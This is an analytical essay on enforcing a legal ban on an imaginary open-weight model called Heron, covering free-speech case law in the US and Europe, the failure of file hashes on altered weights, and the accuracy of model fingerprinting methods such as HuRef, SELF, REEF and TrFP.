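In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write and discuss them, but not to protect the weights. Scher also co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as refusing protection to object code, although the judges in that case left the question open. They still advise legislators to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly, and to write a law that would survive such protection.

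On that assumption, they think a rule requiring approval before release would count as an *administrative prior restraint*, a licensing scheme like the one for films that the Supreme Court considered in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Such a scheme can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify each refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, without regard to content, doesn't need all of these safeguards.

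An outright prohibition is riskier because a court might see it as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. Mark and Scher take the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that publication must threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before a court can block it. The best-known restraint to pass this test came in 1979, when a federal trial judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. An order against publishing weights could likewise become pointless once other people had copies.

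Mark and Scher blur the distinction between prior restraint and punishment after publication. Courts usually reserve the term "prior restraint" for orders and licensing rules that stop publication in advance. A criminal law that punishes people afterwards faces strict or intermediate scrutiny instead. If a government pressed hubs to remove models without going to court, that would be closer to a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

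The standard of scrutiny would also depend on how the law defines a prohibited model. A limit on training compute doesn't concern what a model says, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply. A test of whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen does depend on its answers, and Mark and Scher concede that a court might treat this as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. The definition that best fits the danger is therefore harder to defend. A ban on Chinese models because they repeat Communist Party positions would be harder still. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

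A ban could also be challenged as vague. Defense Distributed complained that nobody could tell which files "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. Krause rejected this because New Jersey's law covers a narrow class of files with a specific function, and a jury can decide whether a file has that function. A capability test such as "gives serious help with a pathogen" is less precise, so a public list of prohibited models would make a capability rule safer from this challenge.

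Congress would also have to pass a law. Mark and Scher found no federal agency with clear authority to restrict model releases in general, and the Supreme Court now expects explicit authorisation from Congress for rules of such economic importance.

### Keeping a prohibited model at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene films at home. Later decisions held that the right to possess such films at home does not include a right to buy, import or transport them, so *Stanley* would not prevent the government from cutting off the supply of weights.

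*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to punish possession of CSAM, even at home. The Supreme Court reasoned that Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures, since each image is a lasting record of abuse and demand for images encourages more abuse. It also mentioned that offenders show such pictures to other children to seduce them. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court read *Osborne* as resting on harm to the children depicted. It struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, which applied even if the images were not obscene, and refused to let the government ban speech because it might encourage a crime later.

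The Seventh Circuit applied these cases to AI in August. According to the opinion, republished by Law.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene pictures of children who do not exist. The judges had "some misgivings" but held that *Stanley* protected possession of the pictures at home, and upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the pictures, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but it does not address the model itself.

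It therefore leaves open whether an American version of Britain's section 72 could punish possessing the generator. Prosecutors would have a better argument if the developer had trained the model on photographs of real abuse. Two of the judges in *Anderegg* suggested that demand for such training material could raise the concerns behind *Osborne* again, but they had too little evidence to decide.

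Neither *Stanley* nor *Osborne* fits a general-purpose model like Heron. Training it involves no abuse, and the danger depends on what a user does later. Under *Free Speech Coalition*, the risk of later misuse is a weak reason to punish possession if the weights are speech, but *Stanley* does not prevent a ban if they are machinery. The closest passage is a footnote to *Stanley*, in which the Supreme Court said that states may still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods. It left open whether they may ban recorded material that could be used to injure the United States, but wrote that "compelling reasons may exist" to override the owner's right.

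### What the government would have to prove

A court that treated weights as speech would want evidence of the danger. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. Because the government did not have to show that an attack was imminent, Mark and Scher argue that a future harm can be serious enough to justify a ban. But the ban in *Holder* applied to people who worked with the groups and did not cover independent speech. A developer who publishes weights for everyone isn't working with terrorists, so *Holder* supports a general ban less strongly than a ban on giving weights to a designated group.

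Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it "in a direct and material way", as Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). For Heron, the best evidence would be a trial comparing novices who use it with its safeguards removed to novices who use search engines and lawful models. If both groups did equally well, a ban would be hard to justify. The government would also need evidence that removing Heron from hubs would keep it from a meaningful number of dangerous people, so doubts about enforcement would become legal arguments against the ban. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why a narrower measure, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders, wouldn't be enough.

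### European courts

European judges would spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to the technical means of sending information as well as the content. A state may restrict that freedom if the law is clear and the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime. The court examines prior restraints with particular care but doesn't presume them unlawful. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test.

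A European government would need much of the same evidence about danger, effectiveness and alternatives. But judges would weigh that evidence on a sliding scale, without first choosing between the American standards, and they would often give the government more latitude on security. British courts would apply Article 10 to section 72 through the Human Rights Act 1998. They could declare the offence incompatible with the Convention, but only Parliament could repeal it.

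## Why does hash matching fail on altered weights?

Hash matching fails on altered weights because an exact hash depends on every bit of a file, and almost anything people do to a model changes some of the bits. Services that scan for CSAM had the same problem with pictures and solved much of it with perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. But a perceptual hash measures what a picture looks like, so this solution doesn't carry over to weights, which have no visual appearance.

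### Exact hashes

Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* explains how MD5, an older cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a fixed-length code. MD5 cuts the file into 512-bit blocks and scrambles the first block into a 128-bit code. It then mixes that code with the second block to get a new code, and continues this way to the end of the file. The last code is the hash.

Every block of a file affects its hash, so a tiny edit changes the whole hash. In Farid's example, a text file containing the words "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" has an MD5 hash that begins 7b2cc72c. Adding a lowercase "a" at the start produces a hash that begins 6df033f2. The two hashes are no more alike than those of unrelated files, so the only useful comparison is whether two hashes are equal. Researchers have also learned to construct different files with the same MD5 hash, so a list of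 prohibited models should use a stronger function, such as SHA-256.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash function produces similar codes for pictures that look similar. Most simplify the picture, measure some coarse features, and compare the resulting codes by distance. For example, PDQ, which Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced as free software, discards colour, shrinks the picture, and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. Each measurement above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s, which gives a 256-bit code.

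A program compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their 256-bit PDQ hashes. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits by chance. PDQ's designers recommend treating a difference of 30 or less as a match. A higher threshold would catch more altered copies but also wrongly flag more pictures.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from Australian police investigations. After they converted the images to other formats, 99.96% still matched the originals. PDQ did worse when they visibly altered the images. It missed just over half of those with a large opaque logo in the corner, and cropping more than about 5% of a picture usually prevented a match.

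PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2009, works on similar principles and produces a longer code of 1,152 bits. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm or the threshold it uses. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a leaked version on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, using two thresholds from earlier research. The stricter threshold produced one false match but missed 24.1% of the pairs that a person would call the same picture. The looser one missed 17.8% and produced 32 false matches. Celebrity portraits resemble one another more than most photographs do, so the error rates may be lower on other material.

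Perceptual hashing is useful despite these errors because people who share a picture want others to see it, so most edits preserve the broad pattern of light and dark. A program can measure that pattern from the file in a fraction of a second.

People want a model for what it does, but a program can't read that from the file as it can with a picture file, which always opens to the same picture. A model's output changes with the prompt, so there is no single output to measure. The stored numbers are a poor substitute, because many different sets of numbers produce nearly the same behaviour.

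### Four weights

A small example shows how little the weights have to change for a hash match to fail. Suppose one step of a model multiplies four inputs (3, 1, 1 and 1) by four weights and adds the results. The table gives the original weights, a fine-tuned version in which each weight has moved slightly, and a 4-bit version of the original. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the 4-bit version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.05 from −0.40 to 0.35.

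| | Original | Fine-tuned | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.31 | 0.312 | 0.30 |
| Second weight | −0.12 | −0.119 | −0.10 |
| Third weight | 0.07 | 0.069 | 0.05 |
| Fourth weight | −0.26 | −0.261 | −0.25 |
| Result of the step | 0.62 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Matches the original's hash? | Yes | No | No |

The three results are close, and in a real model many of the small rounding errors cancel out over thousands of weights. But all four stored values have changed in both altered versions, so neither version's hash resembles the original's.

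Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly. In *ZipLLM*, Wang, Lan and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with three fine-tuned versions and found that the differences between corresponding weights clustered around zero. In one example, a weight is about −0.0155 in one model and about −0.0152 in the other. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the two values differ in only three bits. A person comparing the files side by side would see that they were related, but could not tell this from their hashes.

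Rounding the weights before hashing them would work in the example, because the fine-tuned weights round to the same four levels as the originals. It fails on a full-sized model because some weights always lie near the boundary between two levels. If fine-tuning moves each weight by 0.001 and the levels are 0.05 apart, about 2% of the weights will cross a boundary. In Heron, the imaginary model with 100 billion weights, that is 2 billion changed values, and one is enough to change the hash. An enforcer would have to measure how far apart two models are, as PDQ does with pictures. Methods that do this for models are called model fingerprints.

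### Innocent mismatches

A file's hash can also change when the weights stay the same. Developers often split a large model into several files for easier downloading, and each file has its own hash. Others convert a model from one file format to another because their software requires it. The two most common formats on Hugging Face are safetensors, used mostly for full-precision models, and GGUF, the standard for quantized ones. Some programs reorder a model's tables of weights alphabetically when they save it. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) gives the example of someone who edits one line of descriptive text in a GGUF file of several gigabytes, which changes the hash of the whole file.

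Altered models are also the norm. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in early 2025, 99.64% of the language models there. Nearly all of their makers were adapting lawful models for ordinary reasons, and none was trying to evade a hash list, because no such list existed. If Heron became popular before a government banned it, thousands of derivatives might already be in circulation, with hashes that match nothing on the list.

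### What exact matching still catches

Exact hashes would still find many copies, because people often upload models without changing them. Wang and colleagues found that 1.18 million of the 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face, or 21%, were exact duplicates. A third of repositories, the project folders where users publish models, contained at least one. Many users had re-uploaded popular models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The duplicates tended to be small, and removing them would have saved only 8.2% of the storage.

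These figures describe a hub where nobody had a reason to hide anything, so the share of exact copies might fall after a ban. A hash list would still stop the most convenient form of sharing, downloading the official files and reposting them. It would also catch copies posted by people who did not know the model was prohibited.

If someone publishes an adapter together with the unaltered base model, the base model's files will match the list. But many people publish the adapter alone and leave users to download the base model elsewhere. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, found that 388 of 1,742 sampled repositories (22%) held only small adapters. An adapter made for Heron contains none of Heron's files, so it would match only if the authority had listed the adapter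 itself.

### Hashing a model in pieces

An enforcer could find more altered copies by hashing parts of a file separately, so that a change in one part leaves the other hashes unchanged. Model hubs already do this to save space, since it lets them store data shared by several files only once.

Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes. It scans the file and cuts wherever the data matches a certain pattern, because if it cut at fixed positions, inserting a few bytes would shift every later chunk. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* illustrates this with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", cut into four chunks. Adding "very" before "lazy" changes only the last chunk. The system hashes each chunk and skips uploading any that are already in storage.

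Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reported that 500,000 repositories, holding 20 petabytes, had moved to this system by July 2025. The system would need some changes to enforce a ban, because it compares only a sample of each file's chunks with everything in storage. Checking every chunk against a list of prohibited ones would be a separate job, but not a large one, because Heron's 200 gigabytes would make about 3 million chunks, whose hashes would fit in roughly 100 megabytes.

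Another option is to hash each of the tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model. Safetensors and GGUF files both begin with an index that gives each tensor's name, size and position, so a program can easily hash them one at a time. The hashes stay the same if someone renames the tensors, reorders them or divides them among several files. This would prevent many of the innocent mismatches, but it wouldn't identify a model after fine-tuning or quantization that changes every tensor.

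Wang and colleagues measured how much duplicate data each method finds in a sample of 3,048 fine-tuned models, excluding repositories that contain only adapters. Whole-file hashes identified 3.2% of the data as duplicate, tensor hashes 8.3% and chunk hashes 14.8%. Even with chunk hashes, which cover the smallest pieces, about 85% of the data appeared new, although nearly all of it came from a handful of model families.

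A 64-kilobyte chunk holds about 32,000 16-bit weights, and its hash matches only if all of them stay the same. If each weight independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, the chance of the whole chunk staying unchanged would be about 1 in 80 trillion. Chunk hashing therefore works when fine-tuning leaves whole parts of a model unchanged, as some methods do, but fails when fine-tuning changes all the weights slightly.

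This explains why reported rates vary so much. In early research, Hugging Face found that 30% to 85% of the data was duplicated in some fine-tuned models and in successive snapshots from a single training run. Hugging Face's *Visualizing XLM-RoBERTa Finetune Dedupe* reports about 17% for a group of fine-tuned versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. The broad sample in *ZipLLM* is the better guide to what an enforcer would find, because the researchers chose its models at random.

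These percentages all measure saved storage, so they probably understate how many models an enforcer could link to Heron. A single unchanged tensor might be enough to raise suspicion, even if it made up only 1% of the file. Wang and colleagues did not report how many models shared at least one tensor with their parent, which would be more useful here.

Quantized copies may be easier to catch than fine-tuned ones. A repository of quantized versions of Google's Gemma 2 took up 191 gigabytes as separate files but only 97 after Hugging Face removed duplicate chunks, so the versions shared a lot of data. Quantization also tends to follow standard recipes, and two people who apply the same software and settings to the same model will usually get the same weights. An authority could therefore quantize Heron in the popular ways and add the resulting tensor hashes to the list. It couldn't do this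 for fine-tuned versions, because each one depends on the data its maker used.

Matching smaller pieces also weakens the evidence. Two unrelated models could each contain an all-zero tensor with the same hash. If Heron was derived from a lawful model, the two might also share unchanged tensors. The authority would have to remove these shared tensors from its list, and even then a match would show only that two models have some data in common.

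Whole-file hash matching almost never produces a false match. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, so if hubs compared a trillion files with a list of a million prohibited ones, the chance of any accidental match would be about 1 in 10⁵⁹. A file that doesn't match, however, could be an unrelated model or Heron in a different format. A hub that checked every upload and found no matches could truthfully tell a regulator that it had no exact copies of the listed files, but it wouldn't know whether it was hosting Heron.

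## Can a model be recognised after it has been changed?

An enforcer who can read a model's weights can usually recognise the model after fine-tuning or quantization, and often after pruning or merging. This requires a model fingerprint, which can identify a model without an exact match. Fingerprints work well for checking one suspected model but less well for searching a whole model hub. Most cannot link two models that have no weights in common.

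### Fingerprints in the weights

A developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, then adjusts them through training. Two developers who start from different random numbers get different weights, even if they use the same design and training text. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's trained weights and usually stays close to them.

HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) compares models' weights in two ways. The first method treats each model's weights as one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are in the same proportions and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This result depends on the order in which the file stores the weights, although much of that order can be changed without affecting the model's behaviour. The second method multiplies certain tables of weights together to get quantities that stay the same when the weights are reordered in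 this way.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares two models using their query and key tables, which help determine how much attention a model pays to each earlier word. It multiplies each model's two tables together and calculates the product's singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a table stretches the numbers that pass through it. It keeps the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers and adds up the differences between the models. A total below 24 counts as a match. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, scored 12.7 against the original Llama 2. The closest unrelated model scored 34.5.

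Zhang and colleagues chose a cut-off of 24 for this score, partly because it gave the best accuracy, 99.6%, on a benchmark of 65 models, so that figure may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Any cut-off from 22 to 26 kept the accuracy above 99%.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give the cut-off a clearer meaning by calculating a *p-value*, which is how often two models would agree this closely by chance if their developers had started training from separate sets of random numbers.

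Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. A program compares every row in one model with every row in the other, then pairs up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the pairing should be random, because the numbering of the units is arbitrary. The program measures how orderly the pairing is with Spearman's rank correlation:

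r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's. Suppose a layer of Heron, the imaginary prohibited model, had only five units.

| Unit in Heron | Partner in a fine-tuned copy | Partner in an independent model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of d² | 0 | 14 |
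| r | 1 | 0.3 |

Five units can be paired in 120 ways, so an independent model would produce the perfect match by chance one time in 120. It would reach an r of 0.3 or more about a third of the time. For a real layer with thousands of units, the program calculates t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and looks up the p-value in a standard statistical distribution. It then combines the p-values from all layers into one.

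Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. With the test described above, the p-values for Llama 2 and its descendants were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store accurately. Those descendants included Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

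These p-values are exact only if the two models have the same design and ordinary training produced the order of the units. Zhu and colleagues also built a version for models of different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models. It could also identify which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 to make a smaller model.

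Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, get a p-value from less data. They start with only the table that gives each token its own list of numbers, and find the rotation that best fits one model's table to the other's. If the models are related, almost no rotation is needed. The method still works if someone has changed the model's vocabulary, because it can use the tokens the two vocabularies share.

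### Fingerprints from a running model

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. REEF, a method from 2025, runs the same 200 prompts through two models. It then checks whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also produce similar activations in the other. The comparison works even if the two models have layers of different sizes.

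Unrelated models can also have similar activations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that REEF wrongly matched all 672 pairs of unrelated models tested at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Part of the problem is statistical, because with 200 prompts and 8,192 activations per prompt, REEF's formula gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A correction reduced that to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still had an average similarity of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike, probably because their developers used similar text.

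The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues used REEF to compare Llama 2 with seven unrelated models and got similarities of about 0.2 with one set of questions and 0.6 to 0.7 with sentences from film reviews. Tang and colleagues used the same set of questions on different models and got more than 0.5 for every unrelated pair. An authority would need to fix the prompts in advance, or an accuser could choose a set that produces a match. HuRef's order-independent measure has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues raised its similarity score for Llama 2 and an unrelated Qwen model from 28% to 95% by choosing the input text.

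*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes a way to identify a model's family from how its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Xu and Sheng average the activations for each group of requests, subtract one average from the other, and combine the differences from the middle layers into a *refusal vector*. They compare two models' vectors by cosine similarity. In one test, the method assigned all 76 altered models to the correct family. Similarities between independently trained models averaged less than 0.01.

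This task was easier than policing a hub, because the program only had to pick the closest of six families and every model belonged to one of them. REEF also scored 100% when Xu and Sheng gave it a similar task with 48 models, although it cannot reliably reject unrelated models. Refusal vectors seem better at rejecting them, and a cut-off of 0.2 excluded all the unrelated models Xu and Sheng tried.

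Tang and colleagues proposed TrFP, a method that measures how activations change from layer to layer. For each layer, it records the size of the change, how that size differs from the previous layer's, and the total distance from the starting point. Unrelated models may produce similar activations through different sequences of changes, so the changes should be better evidence of ancestry than the activations themselves. In the main test, TrFP recognised all 98 related pairs of models and rejected all 672 unrelated pairs.

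### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also train a model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then test a suspect model through an ordinary chat window, without seeing its weights. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written description of the prompt and reply into a small change to the weights. A developer could use it to mark each customer's copy differently, so that the mark in a leaked copy would show whose it was.

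Fixed replies often don't survive changes to a model. Xu and Sheng tested two earlier fixed-reply methods on 48 altered models and got the secret reply in only 52% and 58% of cases.

A mark may last longer if the developer spreads it across many answers. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use certain sentence structures in the conclusions of medical or mathematical answers. To check a suspect model, they ask it 100 ordinary questions on the subject and count the answers with those structures. They estimate that an unmarked model uses them in at most about 3% of its answers. Their threshold of 22 such answers keeps the chance of a false match below 1 in 1,000. They found the mark in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, including those where the model had been fine-tuned, pruned or quantized.

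*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) fine-tunes a model to memorise ordinary news passages, rather than to give planted replies, and later checks whether a suspect model gives those passages unusually high probabilities. On models that had not been altered since the fine-tuning, the method recognised 97% to 100% of the planted passages and wrongly accepted at most 5% of others. The check requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many chat services don't reveal.

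All these marks require the developer's cooperation before release. A government could require a mark as a condition of a licence to publish, but it couldn't add one to copies already in circulation. A developer that ignored the licensing rule would have no reason to add one.

### Results after ordinary changes

The table shows how well six fingerprints that nobody has to plant survived four kinds of change. SELF measures distance, so lower numbers are closer, and anything below 24 is a match. The other five measure similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and values near 0 usually mean no relation. The cut-off is 0.5 for HuRef, REEF and TrFP. The figures for those three come from Tang and colleagues, except the HuRef and REEF figures for merged models, which Zhang and colleagues took from REEF's developers.

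| Fingerprint | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, direct | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 0.03 (missed 6 of 6) | Cannot compare | 0.999 |
| HuRef, order-independent | 0.02 to 1.00 (missed 3 of 6) | 0.29 to 0.57 (missed 5 of 6) | Unstable on 1 of 3 | 0.999 |
| SELF (distance) | 0.5 to 21.0 | 2.8 to 23.3 | 0.004 to 0.016 | 2.1 to 2.2 (missed another merge) |
| REEF | 0.995 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 1.00 (missed 1 of 6) | Matched all | 0.94 to 0.96 |
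| Refusal vectors | 0.68 to 0.93 | About 0.3, against sibling models | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| TrFP | 0.999 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.88 on average | 0.81 on average |

REEF's row looks impressive only because the table leaves out unrelated models, which it also matched.

Both HuRef measures fell sharply on CodeLlama and Llemma, the direct one to just above the cut-off and the order-independent one to about 0.02. But those models had 500 billion tokens or more of further training, which few people can afford. On three models with less than 2 billion tokens of further training, both measures stayed above 0.99. Most people who fine-tuned Heron would change it about as little as that, so even the older measures would probably recognise their versions.

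Pruning causes more trouble because it removes rows and columns, so the tables being compared differ in size. SELF gave one pruned version of Llama 2 a distance of 23.3, only just under its cut-off. Merging is hard to detect when one parent contributes little. Zhang and colleagues' method missed a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama, as did the other methods they tried. A merge that was 5% Heron might also go undetected.

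Some published scores also conflict. Tang and colleagues report a direct HuRef similarity of 0.9996, an almost perfect match, between Llama 2 and WizardMath, a fine-tuned version. Zhang and colleagues, using figures from REEF's developers, report 0.025 for the same pair, which is effectively no match. The teams may have prepared the files differently. An authority would need a standard procedure before using such a score against anyone.

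Zhu and colleagues found that deliberate changes can defeat some fingerprints, so these results describe people who weren't trying to hide a model's origin.

### What each check requires

| Fingerprint | Access to the suspect model | Reference material | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, direct | All the weights | A full copy of the weights, about 28 GB for Llama 2 7B | Compare two whole files |
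| SELF | Query and key weights from eight layers | 4,096 numbers | Matrix calculations, without running the model |
| Zhu and colleagues' tests | Weights, and activations in some versions | One or more tables from each layer | Pair up thousands of units per layer |
| REEF, refusal vectors, TrFP | Activations, so in practice the weights | Less than 10 MB | Run a few hundred prompts |
| Planted fingerprints | Outputs, and their probabilities for EverTracer | The secret prompts, passages or sentence structures | Up to a few hundred queries for most methods |

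A model hub stores the files, so it could use any of these methods. An inspector who can only talk to a company's chatbot needs a planted fingerprint. If an adapter is published alone, even a hub would have to apply it to its base model before running any test designed for complete models.

Computing time would be manageable. Suppose a hub runs 200 prompts of 50 tokens each through a model of Heron's size. With 100 billion weights and two operations per weight for each token, that takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 20 seconds on a machine that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reading the 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a second takes another 100 seconds. Checking 2 million models at two minutes each would take about four weeks on 100 such machines, and most models are much smaller than Heron. SELF would take even less computing time, because the weights it needs make up only about 4% of Llama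 2 7B.

### Searching a hub for prohibited copies

False positives are a bigger obstacle than computing time. Suppose a hub holds 2 million models, of which 200 are copies or derivatives of Heron, and a test wrongly flags 1 lawful model in 10,000. It would wrongly flag about 200 of the other 1,999,800 models. Even if the test caught all 200 prohibited models, about half of its flags would be wrong. If it caught 90% of them, 180 of about 380 flags would be correct.

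A hub could review 380 models by hand. It could not safely delete them automatically, because about 200 people would lose lawful work.

Nobody has shown that a fingerprint is even this accurate. TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but a test with a true error rate of 1 in 224 would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. At that rate, the hub would get nearly 9,000 false flags. To support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error, drawn from many more model families than the seven that Tang and colleagues used.

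Researchers usually report what share of derivatives a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. On one benchmark, Zhang and Goldstein found 63% with REEF, 94% with HuRef and 100% with their own method. On the imaginary hub, that 1% would be about 20,000 models.

False flags also increase with the number of prohibited models. If the authority listed 50 unrelated models and the hub compared every upload with each one, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison could produce about 10,000 false flags.

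Tests with exact p-values avoid much of this problem. A hub that acted only on p-values below one in a trillion would expect almost no chance matches among 2 million models, provided the test's assumptions held. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. If Heron had begun as a fine-tune of a popular lawful model, thousands of lawful relatives might match too. The test would work much better if the developer had trained Heron from scratch, because almost every match would then be a descendant of Heron or a merge that contained it.

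A second, different test could remove many of the remaining false flags. If it also flagged 1 in 100 of the lawful models that the first test had wrongly flagged, the 200 false flags would fall to 2. The reduction would be smaller if both tests tended to flag the same lawful models, as two activation-based tests might.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025, a group called the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B while claiming to have trained it from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this and said it had developed and trained the model itself.

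The accusation relied on a simple weight fingerprint. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of their spread, in each of four attention tables per layer. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 0.927, where 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape. Most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

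Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known origins. The curves of Nvidia's Nemotron were almost identical to those of Llama 3.1, its acknowledged parent. Alibaba had converted a small model into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token, and the curves of the two versions were still very similar. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is also a mixture of experts, and the group alleged that Huawei had made it by converting Qwen2.5-14B in the same way.

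The evidence has gaps. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, so shared training methods might account for some of the resemblance. The broadest comparison covered only 12 models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.93. Zhang and Goldstein later found that the method detected 99.2% of derivatives on their benchmark when it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models. That is a good result for such a simple measurement, but a hub could not treat a match as proof because some matches would be false.

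The correlation justified an investigation, but it would be weak grounds for removing Pangu from a hub. Huawei published the weights, so other researchers can run stronger tests on them. Huawei's training records would be better evidence still, because they would show what the weights looked like when training began.

The origin of an earlier model, Miqu-70B, was not disputed. Someone leaked it in early 2024, and the French company Mistral acknowledged that it had made the model by retraining Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' weights, and the result supported Mistral's account, with a p-value too small for the computer to store accurately. The p-values for two unrelated models of the same size were above 0.5.

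### Distilled and retrained models

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Even a perfect weight test would therefore not flag the 8-billion-weight model that a start-up trained on Heron's outputs.

The same is true of a model retrained from scratch with the original recipe. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the data order. They ran four tests at each of four points in training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. If Heron's developer published its training data and code, a well-funded group could make a very similar model without leaving any trace of Heron in the weights.

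Many distilled models inherit weights from a model other than the one whose output they were trained on. DeepSeek made several small models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger R1. Zhang and colleagues measured distances of only 3 to 5 between three of these models and the Qwen or Llama models they came from. A ban on one of those Qwen models would therefore be easy to apply to DeepSeek's version of it, but enforcing a ban on R1 would require other evidence.

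Comparing models' outputs doesn't reliably show whether one was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next words and found that CodeLlama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models with separate origins gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

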